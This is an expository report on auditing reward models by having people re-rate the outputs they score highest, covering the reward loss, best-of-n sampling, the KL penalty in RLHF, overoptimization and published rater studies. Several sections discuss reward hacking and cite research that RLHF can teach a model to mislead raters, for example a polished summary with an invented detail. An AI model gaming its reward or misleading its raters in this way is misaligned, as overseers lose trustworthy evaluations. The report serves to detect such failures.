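# Human re-rating of the highest-scoring outputs of language models, and the errors it misses

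## Reward scores, human ratings and true quality

Developers of language models want outputs that people judge to be good, but people are too slow and too expensive to judge every output of a training run. Developers therefore usually use a reward model, a second model that learns from a sample of human judgments and then scores outputs in place of a person. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training pushes the language model towards outputs with high scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook (Lambert, 2025), treats RLHF as now one part of "post-training", alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. RLHF is used mainly where no program can check the result, on matters like tone, helpfulness or the quality of a summary. In these cases the reward model is only a stand-in for human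 judgment, and one way to check it is to have people re-rate the outputs that it scores highest. The errors this check can find depend on where the score comes from.

### From pairwise judgments to a score

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips on a first date. He met the woman at a festival, where they talked, held hands and danced but did not kiss, and tomorrow they will cycle to the beach. Suppose a language model writes two summaries of this post. The first is accurate but a little flat. The second reads better and covers more, but wrongly says that the two kissed at the festival.

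A paid rater sees the post and both summaries and picks the better one. Stiennon and colleagues gathered about 64,000 such comparisons, more carefully than most. Raters wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the post, and the researchers kept checking the raters' choices against their own. On one subset, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so even careful judges disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs.

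The reward model is itself a language model with an added final layer that outputs a single number. Its training rests on an old statistical model of choice, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores. For each comparison the loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

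where x is the post, y_c the summary that the rater chose, y_r the one that the rater rejected, and r the reward score. Training adjusts the model to make the average loss over all comparisons as small as possible.

If the flat summary scores 1.0 and the polished one 2.0, the difference is 1. σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a rater will pick the polished summary 73% of the time. The loss is 0.31 if the rater picks the polished summary and 1.31 if the rater picks the flat one. In the second case, the next update moves the two scores closer together. A difference of 1 minimizes the average loss when raters choose the polished summary 73% of the time for pairs like this one.

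Only the difference between two scores affects the prediction, so scores of 101 and 102 give the same prediction as scores of 1 and 2. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by giving the human-written summaries in their data an average score of 0. They read differences as odds, so a gap of 0.5 makes the higher-scoring summary about 1.6 times as likely to win as the other. More importantly for this report, the score predicts a rater's choice. If a rater overlooks the invented kiss and picks the polished summary, that choice counts as much in training as the choice of a rater who read the post twice.

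### Optimizing against the score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compares the two common ways of using a reward model. The simpler is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n summaries of the same post, the reward model scores each, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. The language model does not change. A larger n makes the selection stricter, and Gao and colleagues used values of n up to 60,000.

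RLHF changes the language model. It writes a summary, the reward model scores the whole text, and a learning algorithm (in both of these studies proximal policy optimization, PPO) adjusts the language model's parameters so that summaries with better-than-expected scores become more likely. The main runs of Stiennon and colleagues repeated this for a million summaries. Over that many steps a model can drift a long way from where it started, so they subtracted a penalty from the score:

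$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}$$

The fraction is the summary's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the original model. The average of its logarithm over the trained model's outputs is the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the original. Stiennon and colleagues include the penalty to discourage the model from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

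The penalty is fairly weak. With their β of 0.05, a summary that has become twenty times as likely as before loses only 0.15 points. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the known solution to this optimization problem, which multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r/β). At β = 0.05, one extra point of score makes this multiplier nearly 500 million times larger. Real runs move towards this solution but can stop well short of it. Gao and colleagues found that in their set-up the penalty worked much like stopping the training early, with no measurable gain in quality at a given KL divergence, though they warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

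### Three quantities to keep apart

A "good" output can mean one with a high reward score, a high human rating or high true quality. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives each of these three measures its own symbol. The reward score is the number the reward model assigns to the output. The human rating is a person's judgment of the output, usually made by one person in a few minutes. True quality is what a careful judge with enough time and information would conclude, or a known correct answer where one exists.

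In their own experiments, raters had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (word pieces) and ten minutes to judge a program. Three to five people working without a time limit determined the true quality of the answers about passages. A program's true quality depended on whether it passed all of its tests, 34 on average. Summaries have no answer key, but Stiennon and colleagues defined the quality they wanted as how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who reads only the summary.

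By that standard the polished summary of the beach post is bad, because it leads the reader to believe something the post denies. Yet its reward score is high, since raters tend to choose summaries like it, and its human rating may be high too if the rater skims. An output padded with strings of rare words that happen to raise the score, a kind of failure Lambert also describes, has a high score and low true quality too, but anyone who looks at it will reject it. Comparing scores with ratings therefore exposes the gibberish but not the summary's error about the kiss.

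Wen and colleagues argue that the second situation results from the training itself. The reward model learned from human ratings, so it picks up the raters' weaknesses as well as their good judgment. Training that exploits those weaknesses to raise the score can also raise the ratings without improving correctness. At this point that is a hypothesis, and a later section covers their experiment.

The research itself adds to the confusion, because many experiments use no human raters in order to save money. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, which they call the "gold" model, in place of a human judge, and trained smaller reward models on its labels. This is a sensible way to collect thousands of measurements cheaply. But the gold score is also a reward score, so this kind of experiment cannot reveal an error that the gold model also makes.

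### Why the highest-scoring outputs need their own check

Gao and colleagues use the word overoptimization for optimization against a reward model that goes on so long that it begins to hurt the real objective. In this report, it means the stage at which outputs stop improving, or get worse, as reward scores rise. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model still earns high scores on new prompts, but those scores no longer track what the developer wanted.

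The standard test of a reward model can miss this. Ranking accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the output that people preferred, and it is an average, usually over outputs that nobody selected for their scores. A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how little the average may promise. It has three possible outputs, each with a true acceptability and a spurious appeal, and a reward score made up of 60% of the first and 40% of the second. With summaries of the beach post filled in for the abstract outputs, the numbers are these:

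| Summary | How often the model writes it | True acceptability | Spurious appeal | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Accurate, leaves out the plan | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Polished, with the invented kiss | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

When two different summaries are drawn at random, the reward score picks the truly better one 92% of the time, which would look excellent on a benchmark. The same reward model, with the same pairwise accuracy, gives different results under best-of-n sampling as n grows. A single draw has an average acceptability of 0.74. Best-of-4 raises the average to 0.84, because it nearly always finds the accurate and complete summary. Best-of-100 lowers it to 0.47, because a hundred draws include the summary with the invented kiss 87% of the time, and the reward model scores that summary highest.

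Random error in the score would do less damage. If the score equals true quality plus an independent random error, high scores are partly due to positive errors. Gao and colleagues calculate the effect for normally distributed quality and error. When the two vary equally, an output that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better. True quality falls short of the score but still rises with it. They observed true quality falling, which this simple noise cannot fully explain. A rare type of output with a badly inflated score, as in the table, would produce such a fall.

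Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by calculation. They took a reward that ranks outputs correctly except at the very top, where it reverses the order. The results looked acceptable under light optimization but collapsed under stronger optimization. A reward that ranked the best 10% of outputs correctly but misgraded the rest came close to the ideal result at moderate KL divergence. The calculation assumes that outputs of equal true quality always receive equal scores, which excludes cases such as a false summary that gains points by being polished. It therefore supports the claim that errors at the top matter most, but it doesn't show what those errors look like.

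Errors in the scores of other outputs can be harmless. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show for a simplified kind of language model that an output scoring below the model's current average generally loses probability in training, so it seldom matters whether its low score was deserved. They also prove that an error on an output the model almost never writes has a negligible effect. This is compatible with the table because the longer the training run, the rarer an output must be before its score can be safely ignored, and the required rarity rises steeply. At 2%, the invented kiss is common enough that it is likely to appear among the samples in best-of-100.

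They then trained four small language models, of 1 to 3 billion parameters, against 13 different reward models. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement it produced stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They used another reward model as the measure of true quality. Inflated scores at the top could explain the weak correlation, but the paper also shows that a middling score for a common, middling output can stall training for a long time.

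Other groups have found the same gap. *R-Align* (2026) describes training the same 8-billion-parameter language model with each of two reward models that had comparable benchmark results. The reward score climbed steadily in both runs, but in one of them the language model's quality collapsed across general, science, coding and instruction-following tests. The comparison is clean, though it covers only one pair of reward models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training models for reasoning, found that scores on a standard benchmark were useful overall but "not always predictive of RLHF quality", and that how easily a reward model could be exploited mattered more.

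*RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that a reward model's accuracy on the benchmark is a strong signal for best-of-n sampling, but that good accuracy is necessary and not sufficient for RLHF. This fits the arithmetic above as long as n is modest, because a small sample rarely includes outputs whose scores are badly wrong.

In a relabeling audit, people give optimized outputs new ratings, and the auditor compares these with the reward scores to find high-scoring outputs that deserved lower scores. The comparison can find only errors that the raters notice, so it doesn't show how many of the outputs they approve are also wrong.

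## How a relabeling audit is run

Suppose an auditor wants to check a reward model that scores summaries of Reddit posts. The auditor takes 250 posts, has the language model write 64 summaries of each, scores all 16,000 with the reward model, and keeps the highest-scoring summary of each post. Raters then judge these 250 summaries together with others that were not selected by score, without knowing which are which. The auditor compares their judgments with the ratings predicted from the reward scores. The choices made at each step affect which errors the audit can find.

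### Choosing prompts and selecting outputs

The posts should be new to the reward model. If it was trained on judgments about the same posts, its scores for them may be unusually accurate, and the audit would then overstate its general accuracy. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to answer questions from a Reddit forum by searching the web and citing what it found. They used separate sets of questions for imitation training, the reward model and reinforcement learning, and set aside about 5,500 of their 21,500 comparisons for evaluation only.

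The posts should also resemble those the model will be given in use, including difficult ones. When Nakano and colleagues gave their model questions written to elicit common misconceptions, it sometimes quoted highly unreliable sources. An audit that used only ordinary forum questions could easily have missed this problem.

The auditor then draws the outputs with the developer's settings. Temperature, which controls how much the outputs vary, matters most, because at temperature zero the model writes the same summary 64 times, leaving no different outputs to choose between.

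The audit selects summaries by comparing scores within each post. Pooling all 16,000 summaries and taking the 250 with the highest scores would be a mistake. Only score differences between summaries of the same post matter in training, so comparing scores across posts may not show which summary is better.

For comparison, the auditor needs outputs that nobody selected, such as one more summary of each post. Their ratings show how good the model's ordinary outputs are, and so how much selection improved quality. Including these outputs also keeps raters from learning that everything they see is supposed to be excellent. Stiennon and colleagues sent raters batches that mixed summaries from the model in training, the original model, the people who wrote the posts, and various baselines.

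### Collecting the judgments

Raters who know that a summary scored highest may judge it more leniently, or may look harder for faults. Removing the label does not always hide the source. When Nakano and colleagues compared their model's answers with the highest-voted answers on Reddit, they stripped out the citations and hired new raters who had never seen the project's detailed instructions. They still did not consider the comparison fully blind, because the model and the Reddit users wrote in different styles. This is less of a problem in a best-of-n audit, where the selected and unselected outputs come from the same model. After a long RLHF run, however, the style may have changed so much that raters recognize it at once.

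Raters can compare two outputs or rate each one on a scale. Comparisons match the way the reward model learned, and they produce a win rate, the share of pairs in which raters prefer the selected output. Nakano and colleagues count a tie as half a win. But a win rate counts a narrow loss the same as a disastrous one. If the selected summaries are slightly better on nine posts and badly misleading on the tenth, the win rate is still 90%. Ratings on a scale can show the difference, especially if raters score several qualities separately. Stiennon and colleagues had raters give summaries up to seven points each for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. A rater who notices the invented kiss in the summary of the beach post can mark down its accuracy while still preferring it overall.

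How carefully raters work matters at least as much as the form of the question. In the web-search project, raters read each answer with its references, rated how trustworthy the references were, and marked how well they supported each claim before giving an overall preference. Most of these steps were optional in nine out of ten comparisons. A comparison took about ten minutes on average, and two raters who judged the same pair agreed 73% of the time. Nakano and colleagues considered it too difficult and subjective for raters to research the facts independently, so raters only had to decide whether each claim was supported by a reliable reference or was common knowledge. An answer that cites a reliable page but leaves out contrary evidence can pass this check.

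Agreement also depends on which outputs the auditor pairs up. Stiennon and colleagues found agreement of about 85% for their best raters on the easiest comparisons, but only about 65% for their weakest raters on the hardest, where both summaries came from the same RLHF model. Taking the most common answer of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but they usually collected one judgment per pair so they could cover more pairs. An auditor estimating an average over many posts should normally do the same, but needs several raters to tell whether a particular summary is bad.

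### Comparing judgments with predictions

For each pair, the predicted probability that a rater picks the selected summary is σ of the difference between the two scores. The predicted win rate is the average of these probabilities over the 250 pairs. If the predicted win rate is 80% and raters pick the selected summary in 70% of the pairs, the shortfall is 10 percentage points.

This prediction depends on the scale of the scores. If a developer doubles every score, best-of-n sampling still picks the same outputs, but the predicted win rates become more extreme. Gao and colleagues therefore rescaled each reward model after training so that its predictions fitted a separate set of judgments as closely as possible. An auditor can use the unselected outputs to find the scale on which the scores best predict raters' choices between them, and then check whether the same scale works for the selected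 outputs.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, avoid the question of scale. They measure a reward model by how often it puts two ordinary outputs in the wrong order, and they judge best-of-n sampling by its win rate. They prove that, by these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n does as well as any method that selects from the same model's outputs, though if n is too large, the reward model's errors still dominate the selection. They also show that a low rate of ordering mistakes does not guarantee a small loss of average true quality, which is another reason to collect ratings as well as comparisons.

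### How far selection moves the outputs

The KL divergence gives a rough measure of how hard an audit has pushed. Take one output, and let u be the share of the model's outputs that score lower. For this output to win, the other n − 1 draws must all score lower, which happens with probability uⁿ⁻¹, and any of the n draws could be the one that produced it. Best-of-n sampling therefore multiplies its probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of this multiplier over the winners is

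$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 64 this gives a KL divergence of about 3.2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and for n = 2048, the largest value Stiennon and colleagues used, about 6.6. The largest experiment of Gao and colleagues, with n = 60,000, reached about 10. Each doubling of n adds at most about 0.7 nats, so the computation needed to draw the outputs grows much faster than the KL divergence.

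The formula is exact only if two draws can never tie. Otherwise it is an upper bound. If a model has just two possible outputs, each with probability one half, selection can at most make one of them certain. That gives a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.7 nats, while the formula gives 3.2 for n = 64. The formula can never be too low, because if every draw came with a random number to break ties, the formula would be exact for the output and its number together, and discarding the number can only reduce the divergence. For summaries of 40 words the gap is usually tiny, because any particular summary is very unlikely, but it can matter for one-word answers or low temperatures.

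KL divergence is a poor guide for comparing best-of-n sampling with RLHF. Nakano and colleagues stopped the reinforcement learning of their largest model at about 12 nats. By the formula, best-of-n sampling would need an n of about 440,000 to reach the same divergence. But much of the divergence in reinforcement learning doesn't raise the score, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n for the same improvement. Stiennon and colleagues found that outputs from the two methods had similar human ratings when their average reward scores were equal, even though the RLHF model had moved further from the original model. An auditor using a best-of-n audit as a stand-in for an audit of an RLHF model should therefore match the reward scores, though the match is still imperfect. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning at first needed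 a larger rise in reward score for the same gain in quality, but it later reached a higher peak quality.

### Every value of n from one batch

An audit at a single n cannot show where quality stops improving. Running a new audit for each n would waste most of the outputs, and Nakano and colleagues found a way to avoid this. Draw N outputs once and sort them by reward score from lowest to highest. Then ask what would happen if best-of-n sampling had seen only n of them, and average over every possible group of n. The output at rank i wins a group if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 outputs below it, so its weight is

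$$w_i = \binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

and the estimate is the weighted sum of the outputs' ratings.

With N = 4 and n = 2 there are six possible pairs. The lowest-ranked output wins none of them, the next wins one, the next two and the top one three, so the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Suppose raters give the four summaries, in order of reward score, 3, 5, 6 and 4 points out of 7. The estimates are:

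| n | Weights, from lowest to highest reward score | Estimated rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 4.83 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 4.50 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 4.00 |

Ratings rise at first and then fall, because the summary with the highest reward score is not the one raters like best. Four summaries of one post are too few to support a conclusion, so the auditor averages the estimates over many posts.

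Using the estimator with human ratings takes a lot of rater time, because it needs a rating for every output that carries weight. At ten minutes per judgment, 64 outputs would take more than ten hours for a single question. Nakano and colleagues instead used the estimator with a second reward model, trained on separate comparisons, and collected human judgments at only a few values of n. The second reward model predicted those judgments well up to n = 64. They expected it to become too optimistic at larger n, because selection would eventually favor outputs that both reward models overrate. This mixed design is sensible as long as the human judgments extend to the largest n the auditor wants to make a claim about.

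The estimates for different n also use the same outputs. If the batch contains an unusually bad top output, it lowers the estimate at every n, and most at n = N, where each post contributes a single output. A smooth curve can therefore make the estimates look more certain than they are.

### Why selected outputs disappoint even without an exploit

Suppose the audit finds that selected summaries earn less than their scores promised. This does not yet show that the reward model has a weakness that training could exploit, because random error in the scores has the same effect. To see how large the effect is in an audit, split the score into two parts:

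$$s = v + e$$

Here v is the rater's value, meaning what raters would on average think of the output, and e is the reward model's own error. (A later section splits the rater's value again, into true quality and the errors that raters share with the reward model.) Let both be normally distributed with mean zero and independent of each other, with a variance of 1.5 for the value and 0.5 for the error. By the formula of Gao and colleagues, the average value of outputs with score s is

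$$E[v\mid s] = \frac{1.5}{1.5+0.5}\,s = 0.75\,s$$

In this example, raters give outputs that the reward model scored 4 a rating of 3 on average, even though the model is not biased in favor of any kind of output. This happens because outputs with a value of 3 are much more common than outputs with a value of 5, so a score of 4 is more likely to be an overestimate of a 3 than an underestimate of a 5.

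Selection makes this more visible. Under the same assumptions, the average winner looks like this:

| n | Reward score | Rater's value | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.87 | 0.62 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 2.49 | 0.83 |
| 2048 | 4.87 | 3.65 | 1.22 |

The shortfall is a quarter of the score at every n, so it more than triples from n = 4 to n = 2048 as the scores rise. An auditor could mistake this for growing exploitation, but stricter selection keeps finding better outputs, and multiplying the scores by 0.75 would remove the shortfall completely. Rescaling the scores based on unselected outputs removes the shortfall that ordinary error produces. Some reward models need no correction because their scores already fit raters' choices between ordinary outputs. For these models, any clear shortfall among the selected outputs is worth investigating.

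When there is an exploit, the ratings of ordinary outputs follow the scores after rescaling, but the ratings of the winners level off or fall as the scores rise. The low-rated winners also tend to share a feature. Stiennon and colleagues took summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people do not ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. Their smaller reward model preferred the version with the added question about two-thirds of the time, and the larger one only about a quarter of the time. In an audit, such an exploit would show up as lower ratings for winners with the added question than for other winners with the same score.

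A fall in ratings alone does not prove an exploit. It rules out independent, normally distributed error, but independent error with more extreme values could still cause it. Gao and colleagues thought the fall in their experiments came mainly from outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data. An auditor has to read the outputs to tell these explanations apart. An auditor who finds a suspicious feature can add it to ordinary outputs, as Stiennon and colleagues did with the question, and see whether the reward score goes up.

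### How deep the search goes and how precise the result is

Best-of-64 sampling covers roughly the top 1.6% of a model's outputs for each post. It gives very little information about rarer outputs, since the winner comes from the top 0.1% in only about 6% of cases, or about 16 of the 250 posts.

Suppose one summary in 100,000 has a feature that gets a very high score. The audit's 16,000 summaries have about a 15% chance of including one. A reinforcement learning run of a million summaries, the length that Stiennon and colleagues used, would include about ten, and more once training began to reward the feature. So a best-of-64 audit that finds no problems is good evidence about a product that uses best-of-64 sampling, but much weaker evidence about an RLHF model. An auditor of an RLHF model should have people rate that model's own outputs.

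Precision depends on the number of judgments. If raters prefer the selected output in a share p of m independent comparisons, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$$

With 250 judgments and p near 50%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 6 points in each direction. The best model of Nakano and colleagues beat human-written answers 56% of the time, which would be barely distinguishable from a tie with only 250 judgments. Changes in the win rate are even harder to measure. If the auditor collects 250 judgments each at n = 16 and n = 64, the difference between the two win rates has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the auditor could easily miss a real decline of 5 points.

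At ten minutes each, 250 comparisons take about 42 hours of work. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 2,500 comparisons and more than 400 hours.

The formula also assumes that judgments are independent, which is optimistic. In the web-search project, five raters supplied about half of the data. If one of them tends to overrate confident prose, collecting more judgments from that person will not average out the bias. Judgments of the same post are also related, because that post's peculiarities affect all of them. With a fixed budget, it is usually better to add posts and raters than to collect more judgments on the same posts or from the same raters.

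Drawing more outputs, however, adds no rating time. With 250 posts, raising n from 64 to 2048 summaries per post means scoring 512,000 summaries, but people still judge only the 250 winners. This makes the search much deeper without changing the precision.

### Light and heavy tails

How much an auditor can infer about larger values of n from an audit at one value depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Statisticians call the tail of a distribution light if its probabilities shrink at least as fast as an exponential curve, and heavy if they shrink more slowly. A real reward model can only output a limited range of numbers, so an auditor needs to know how quickly large errors become rare within the range that selection can reach.

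Keep the rater's value normal with variance 1.5 and change only the error. For outputs with a very high score s, the share that have value v is proportional to

$$p(v)\,f(s-v)$$

where p is the distribution of values and f the distribution of errors. The highest scores come from whichever combination of value and error is least improbable.

If the error is normally distributed, large values and large errors both become rarer at an increasing rate. A high score therefore most likely comes from a mixture of the two, and value still contributes three-quarters of each extra point.

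If the error has the same variance of 0.5 and an exponential tail, which only just counts as light, each extra point of error is about seven times rarer than the last, however large the error already is. Each extra point of value is rarer than the last by a growing factor. The two rates are equal at a value of 3. Beyond that, nearly all additional score comes from error, so the average value of the highest-scoring outputs levels off at 3.

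If the error has a heavy tail, such as a power law's, an error of 101 is almost as common as an error of 100. The outputs with the highest scores are then ordinary outputs with huge errors. As selection gets stricter, the average value of the selected outputs rises at first and then falls back to zero.

An audit at n = 64 can hardly distinguish even normal from exponential error. At a score of 3.31, the average value is 2.48 with normal error and 2.35 with exponential error. Raters would prefer outputs with these values to an output of value zero about 92% and 91% of the time. With 250 judgments, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points, which is larger than the difference between those two rates.

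A better design compares strongly selected outputs directly with less strongly selected ones. At a score of 4.87, typical of n = 2048, the average value is 3.65 under normal error and 2.88 under exponential error. If raters compare such an output with one scored 3.31, and each has the average value for its score, the predicted win rate is 76% under normal error and 63% under exponential error. 250 judgments are enough to detect this 13-point difference. However, raters must choose between two good summaries, the kind of comparison on which Stiennon and colleagues found the least agreement.

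The auditor can also examine the distribution of scores, which can be collected by the million without any raters. If extremely high scores are more common than they would be under a normal distribution, either some outputs are extraordinarily good or the reward model sometimes makes very large errors. Having people rate a few dozen of those outputs would usually show which. However, any statement about the tail beyond the highest score the auditor has sampled is an extrapolation, because error distributions that are nearly identical over the audited outputs can still differ completely for outputs that appear once in a million draws.

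Accuracy on ordinary outputs does not close this gap either. Best-of-n sampling multiplies the probability of any output by at most n, so the mean squared error among the winners can be up to n times as large as among ordinary draws. If a reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary draws is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, its error among winners could be as high as 0.08 for n = 64 and 0.45 for n = 2048. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on the loss from best-of-n sampling that contains a term of this size, and they construct cases where the loss grows this fast, apart from logarithmic factors. In these cases, the reward model's errors fall on rare outputs, like the summary with the invented kiss in the earlier table.

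The limit has a second term, which shrinks as n grows because a larger sample is more likely to include a good output. The best n balances the two terms. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems rose with n and then declined. They warn that a developer may be unable to predict where the decline will begin, especially for an individual prompt. To find that point, an auditor has to collect ratings at several values of n, including some larger than the one the developer plans to use.

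## What raters found as optimization increased

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues collected human ratings at several strengths of optimization. They trained several summarizers with PPO against the same reward model, each with a different KL penalty, instead of varying n. Raters then compared each summarizer's outputs with human-written reference summaries. The reward model also predicts the results of these comparisons. A summary that scores 2 should beat an average reference, which scores 0, about 88% of the time.

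Under light optimization, raters liked the summaries more as the reward scores rose. Under heavier optimization, they liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted. Eventually, higher scores went with lower rater preference, so a developer choosing between two summarizers would have done better to pick the one with the lower score.

This happened at KL divergences well beyond those of the models that Stiennon and colleagues presented as their best. The overoptimized summarizer whose samples they published was at 250 nats, while their final models were at 18 nats (1.3 billion parameters) and 14 nats (6.7 billion). But KL divergence is sensitive to the penalty coefficient β. In other runs against the same early reward model, halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 raised the divergence from 3.8 to 19 nats.

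Optimization clearly helped at the final settings. Raters preferred the smaller optimized model's summaries to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had learned only from human-written examples. They gave a perfect overall rating to 45% of the larger optimized model's summaries and 23% of the references.

### What the overoptimized summaries looked like

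One of the posts is by a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wants to learn gymnastics. The summarizer at 250 nats calls him a "dude" who "stubbornly" puts the hobby off, "negatively effecting long term fitness progress both personally and academically thoght wise?", and ends with a profane request for a change of policy. The same phrases and misspellings recur in its summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a roommate who pockets the rent and a password left on a work computer. Stiennon and colleagues note that these summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts.

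The curve fell because raters easily found this exploit. If the summaries had been fluent but included invented details, the curve might have fallen later or not at all.

The curve is also for an early reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about 47,000 comparisons. The researchers added about 17,600 more to train the final reward models. According to their list of sources, about 15,000 of these included at least one output optimized against the early reward model or a larger version of it, so people were judging optimized outputs, as in a relabeling audit. It is hard to say how much training on these judgments helped, because the added comparisons also enlarged the data by more than a third.

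The larger version of the final reward model agreed with raters on 70% of pairs of summaries from a summarizer that had only imitated human examples, but on 62% of pairs from the summarizer trained against it. Raters also agreed with each other less on the second kind of pair, 60% of the time (with a standard error of about 6 points) instead of 71%. Most of the drop in the reward model's agreement is therefore probably because it is harder to choose between two good summaries. An auditor who reports only the reward model's agreement with raters could mistake the drop for exploitation.

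### Best-of-n sampling against a reward model and against ROUGE

Stiennon and colleagues also ran best-of-n sampling with n up to 2048, using outputs from their smaller imitation-trained model. They compared three reward models against ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary.

Selecting by ROUGE made raters' preference peak at a smaller n and a much lower level than selecting by any of the reward models. Quality also appeared to fall much faster past the peak. Word overlap predicts raters' preferences poorly even before selection becomes strict. ROUGE matched those preferences on about 57% of pairs from the imitation-trained models and on 50% of pairs from the RLHF model, which is no better than chance.

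Overoptimization therefore also happens with measures other than reward models, and a reward model trained on human judgments can allow more selection than a cruder measure before outputs get worse. But the best-of-n runs stop at about 6.6 nats, so they don't cover the high scores that a long PPO run can reach.

### Answers from a web-browsing model

A year later, Nakano and colleagues used human raters to test two ways of optimizing against the same reward model. Both started from a 175-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate people. Raters preferred that model's best-of-64 answers to its ordinary answers 68% of the time, and preferred answers from a version trained further by reinforcement learning 58% of the time. These win rates correspond to gains of about 0.75 and 0.32 points in reward score, so reinforcement learning produced less than half the improvement. Combining the two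 methods brought little benefit over best-of-n sampling alone.

Nakano and colleagues offer several explanations for why best-of-n sampling did better than reinforcement learning. Best-of-64 sampling makes 64 attempts at every question, so it uses much more computation when it answers. It can also visit many more websites before the reward model judges what it found, which helps when search results are unpredictable. And it doesn't need the careful tuning that reinforcement learning does. These advantages would remain even with a perfect reward model.

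Their remaining explanation is overoptimization. The reward model was trained mainly on outputs from imitation-trained models and best-of-n sampling, so it may have been easier to exploit through reinforcement learning than through best-of-n sampling. This is plausible, particularly since Stiennon and colleagues added thousands of comparisons of PPO outputs to their own training data. But the two win rates are not enough to distinguish this explanation from the others, so the 10-point gap is weak evidence that reinforcement learning exploited the reward model.

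The measured advantage of reinforcement learning also depends on the baseline. Nakano and colleagues initially saw a larger advantage over the imitation-trained model, but much of it disappeared once they had tuned that model's training length and temperature. Without that tuning, they could have credited the reward model with a difference that was due to the baseline's settings.

Their second reward model predicted raters' preferences well under best-of-n sampling, but they call it a good predictor only for outputs that did not come from reinforcement learning against a reward model. The second model was trained on different comparisons drawn from the same mixture of outputs, so answers produced by reinforcement learning were probably unfamiliar to it as well. A held-out reward model can therefore replace human raters fairly safely under mild selection, but it is less reliable under heavier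 optimization, which gives an auditor the most reason to worry.

### Replacing the raters with a larger reward model

It is expensive to use human ratings to learn how the curve depends on the size of the reward model or the amount of its data. At 2,500 comparisons per point, measuring ten points on the curve for each of ten reward models would take 250,000 comparisons, nearly four times as many as in the data set of Stiennon and colleagues. At the web-search raters' pace, this would take more than 40,000 hours.

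Gao and colleagues give this expense as their reason for using a gold model. Their gold model was a reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained models to follow instructions. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the output with the higher score as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. After optimizing against these smaller models, they scored the results with the gold model.

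With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the following curves fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

R is the gain in gold score over the original model. The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model (this β is not the KL penalty). α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly overoptimization lowers it. The researchers chose the first curve after seeing results up to n = 1000, then tested it up to n = 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is better evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen.

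Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks. Best-of-n sampling peaks at d = α/2β and reinforcement learning at d = exp(α/β − 1). The next table shows how much of the maximum gain remains on either side of the peak:

| KL divergence relative to its value at the peak | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| 2.25 times | 75% | 89% |
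| 4 times | 0% | 61% |

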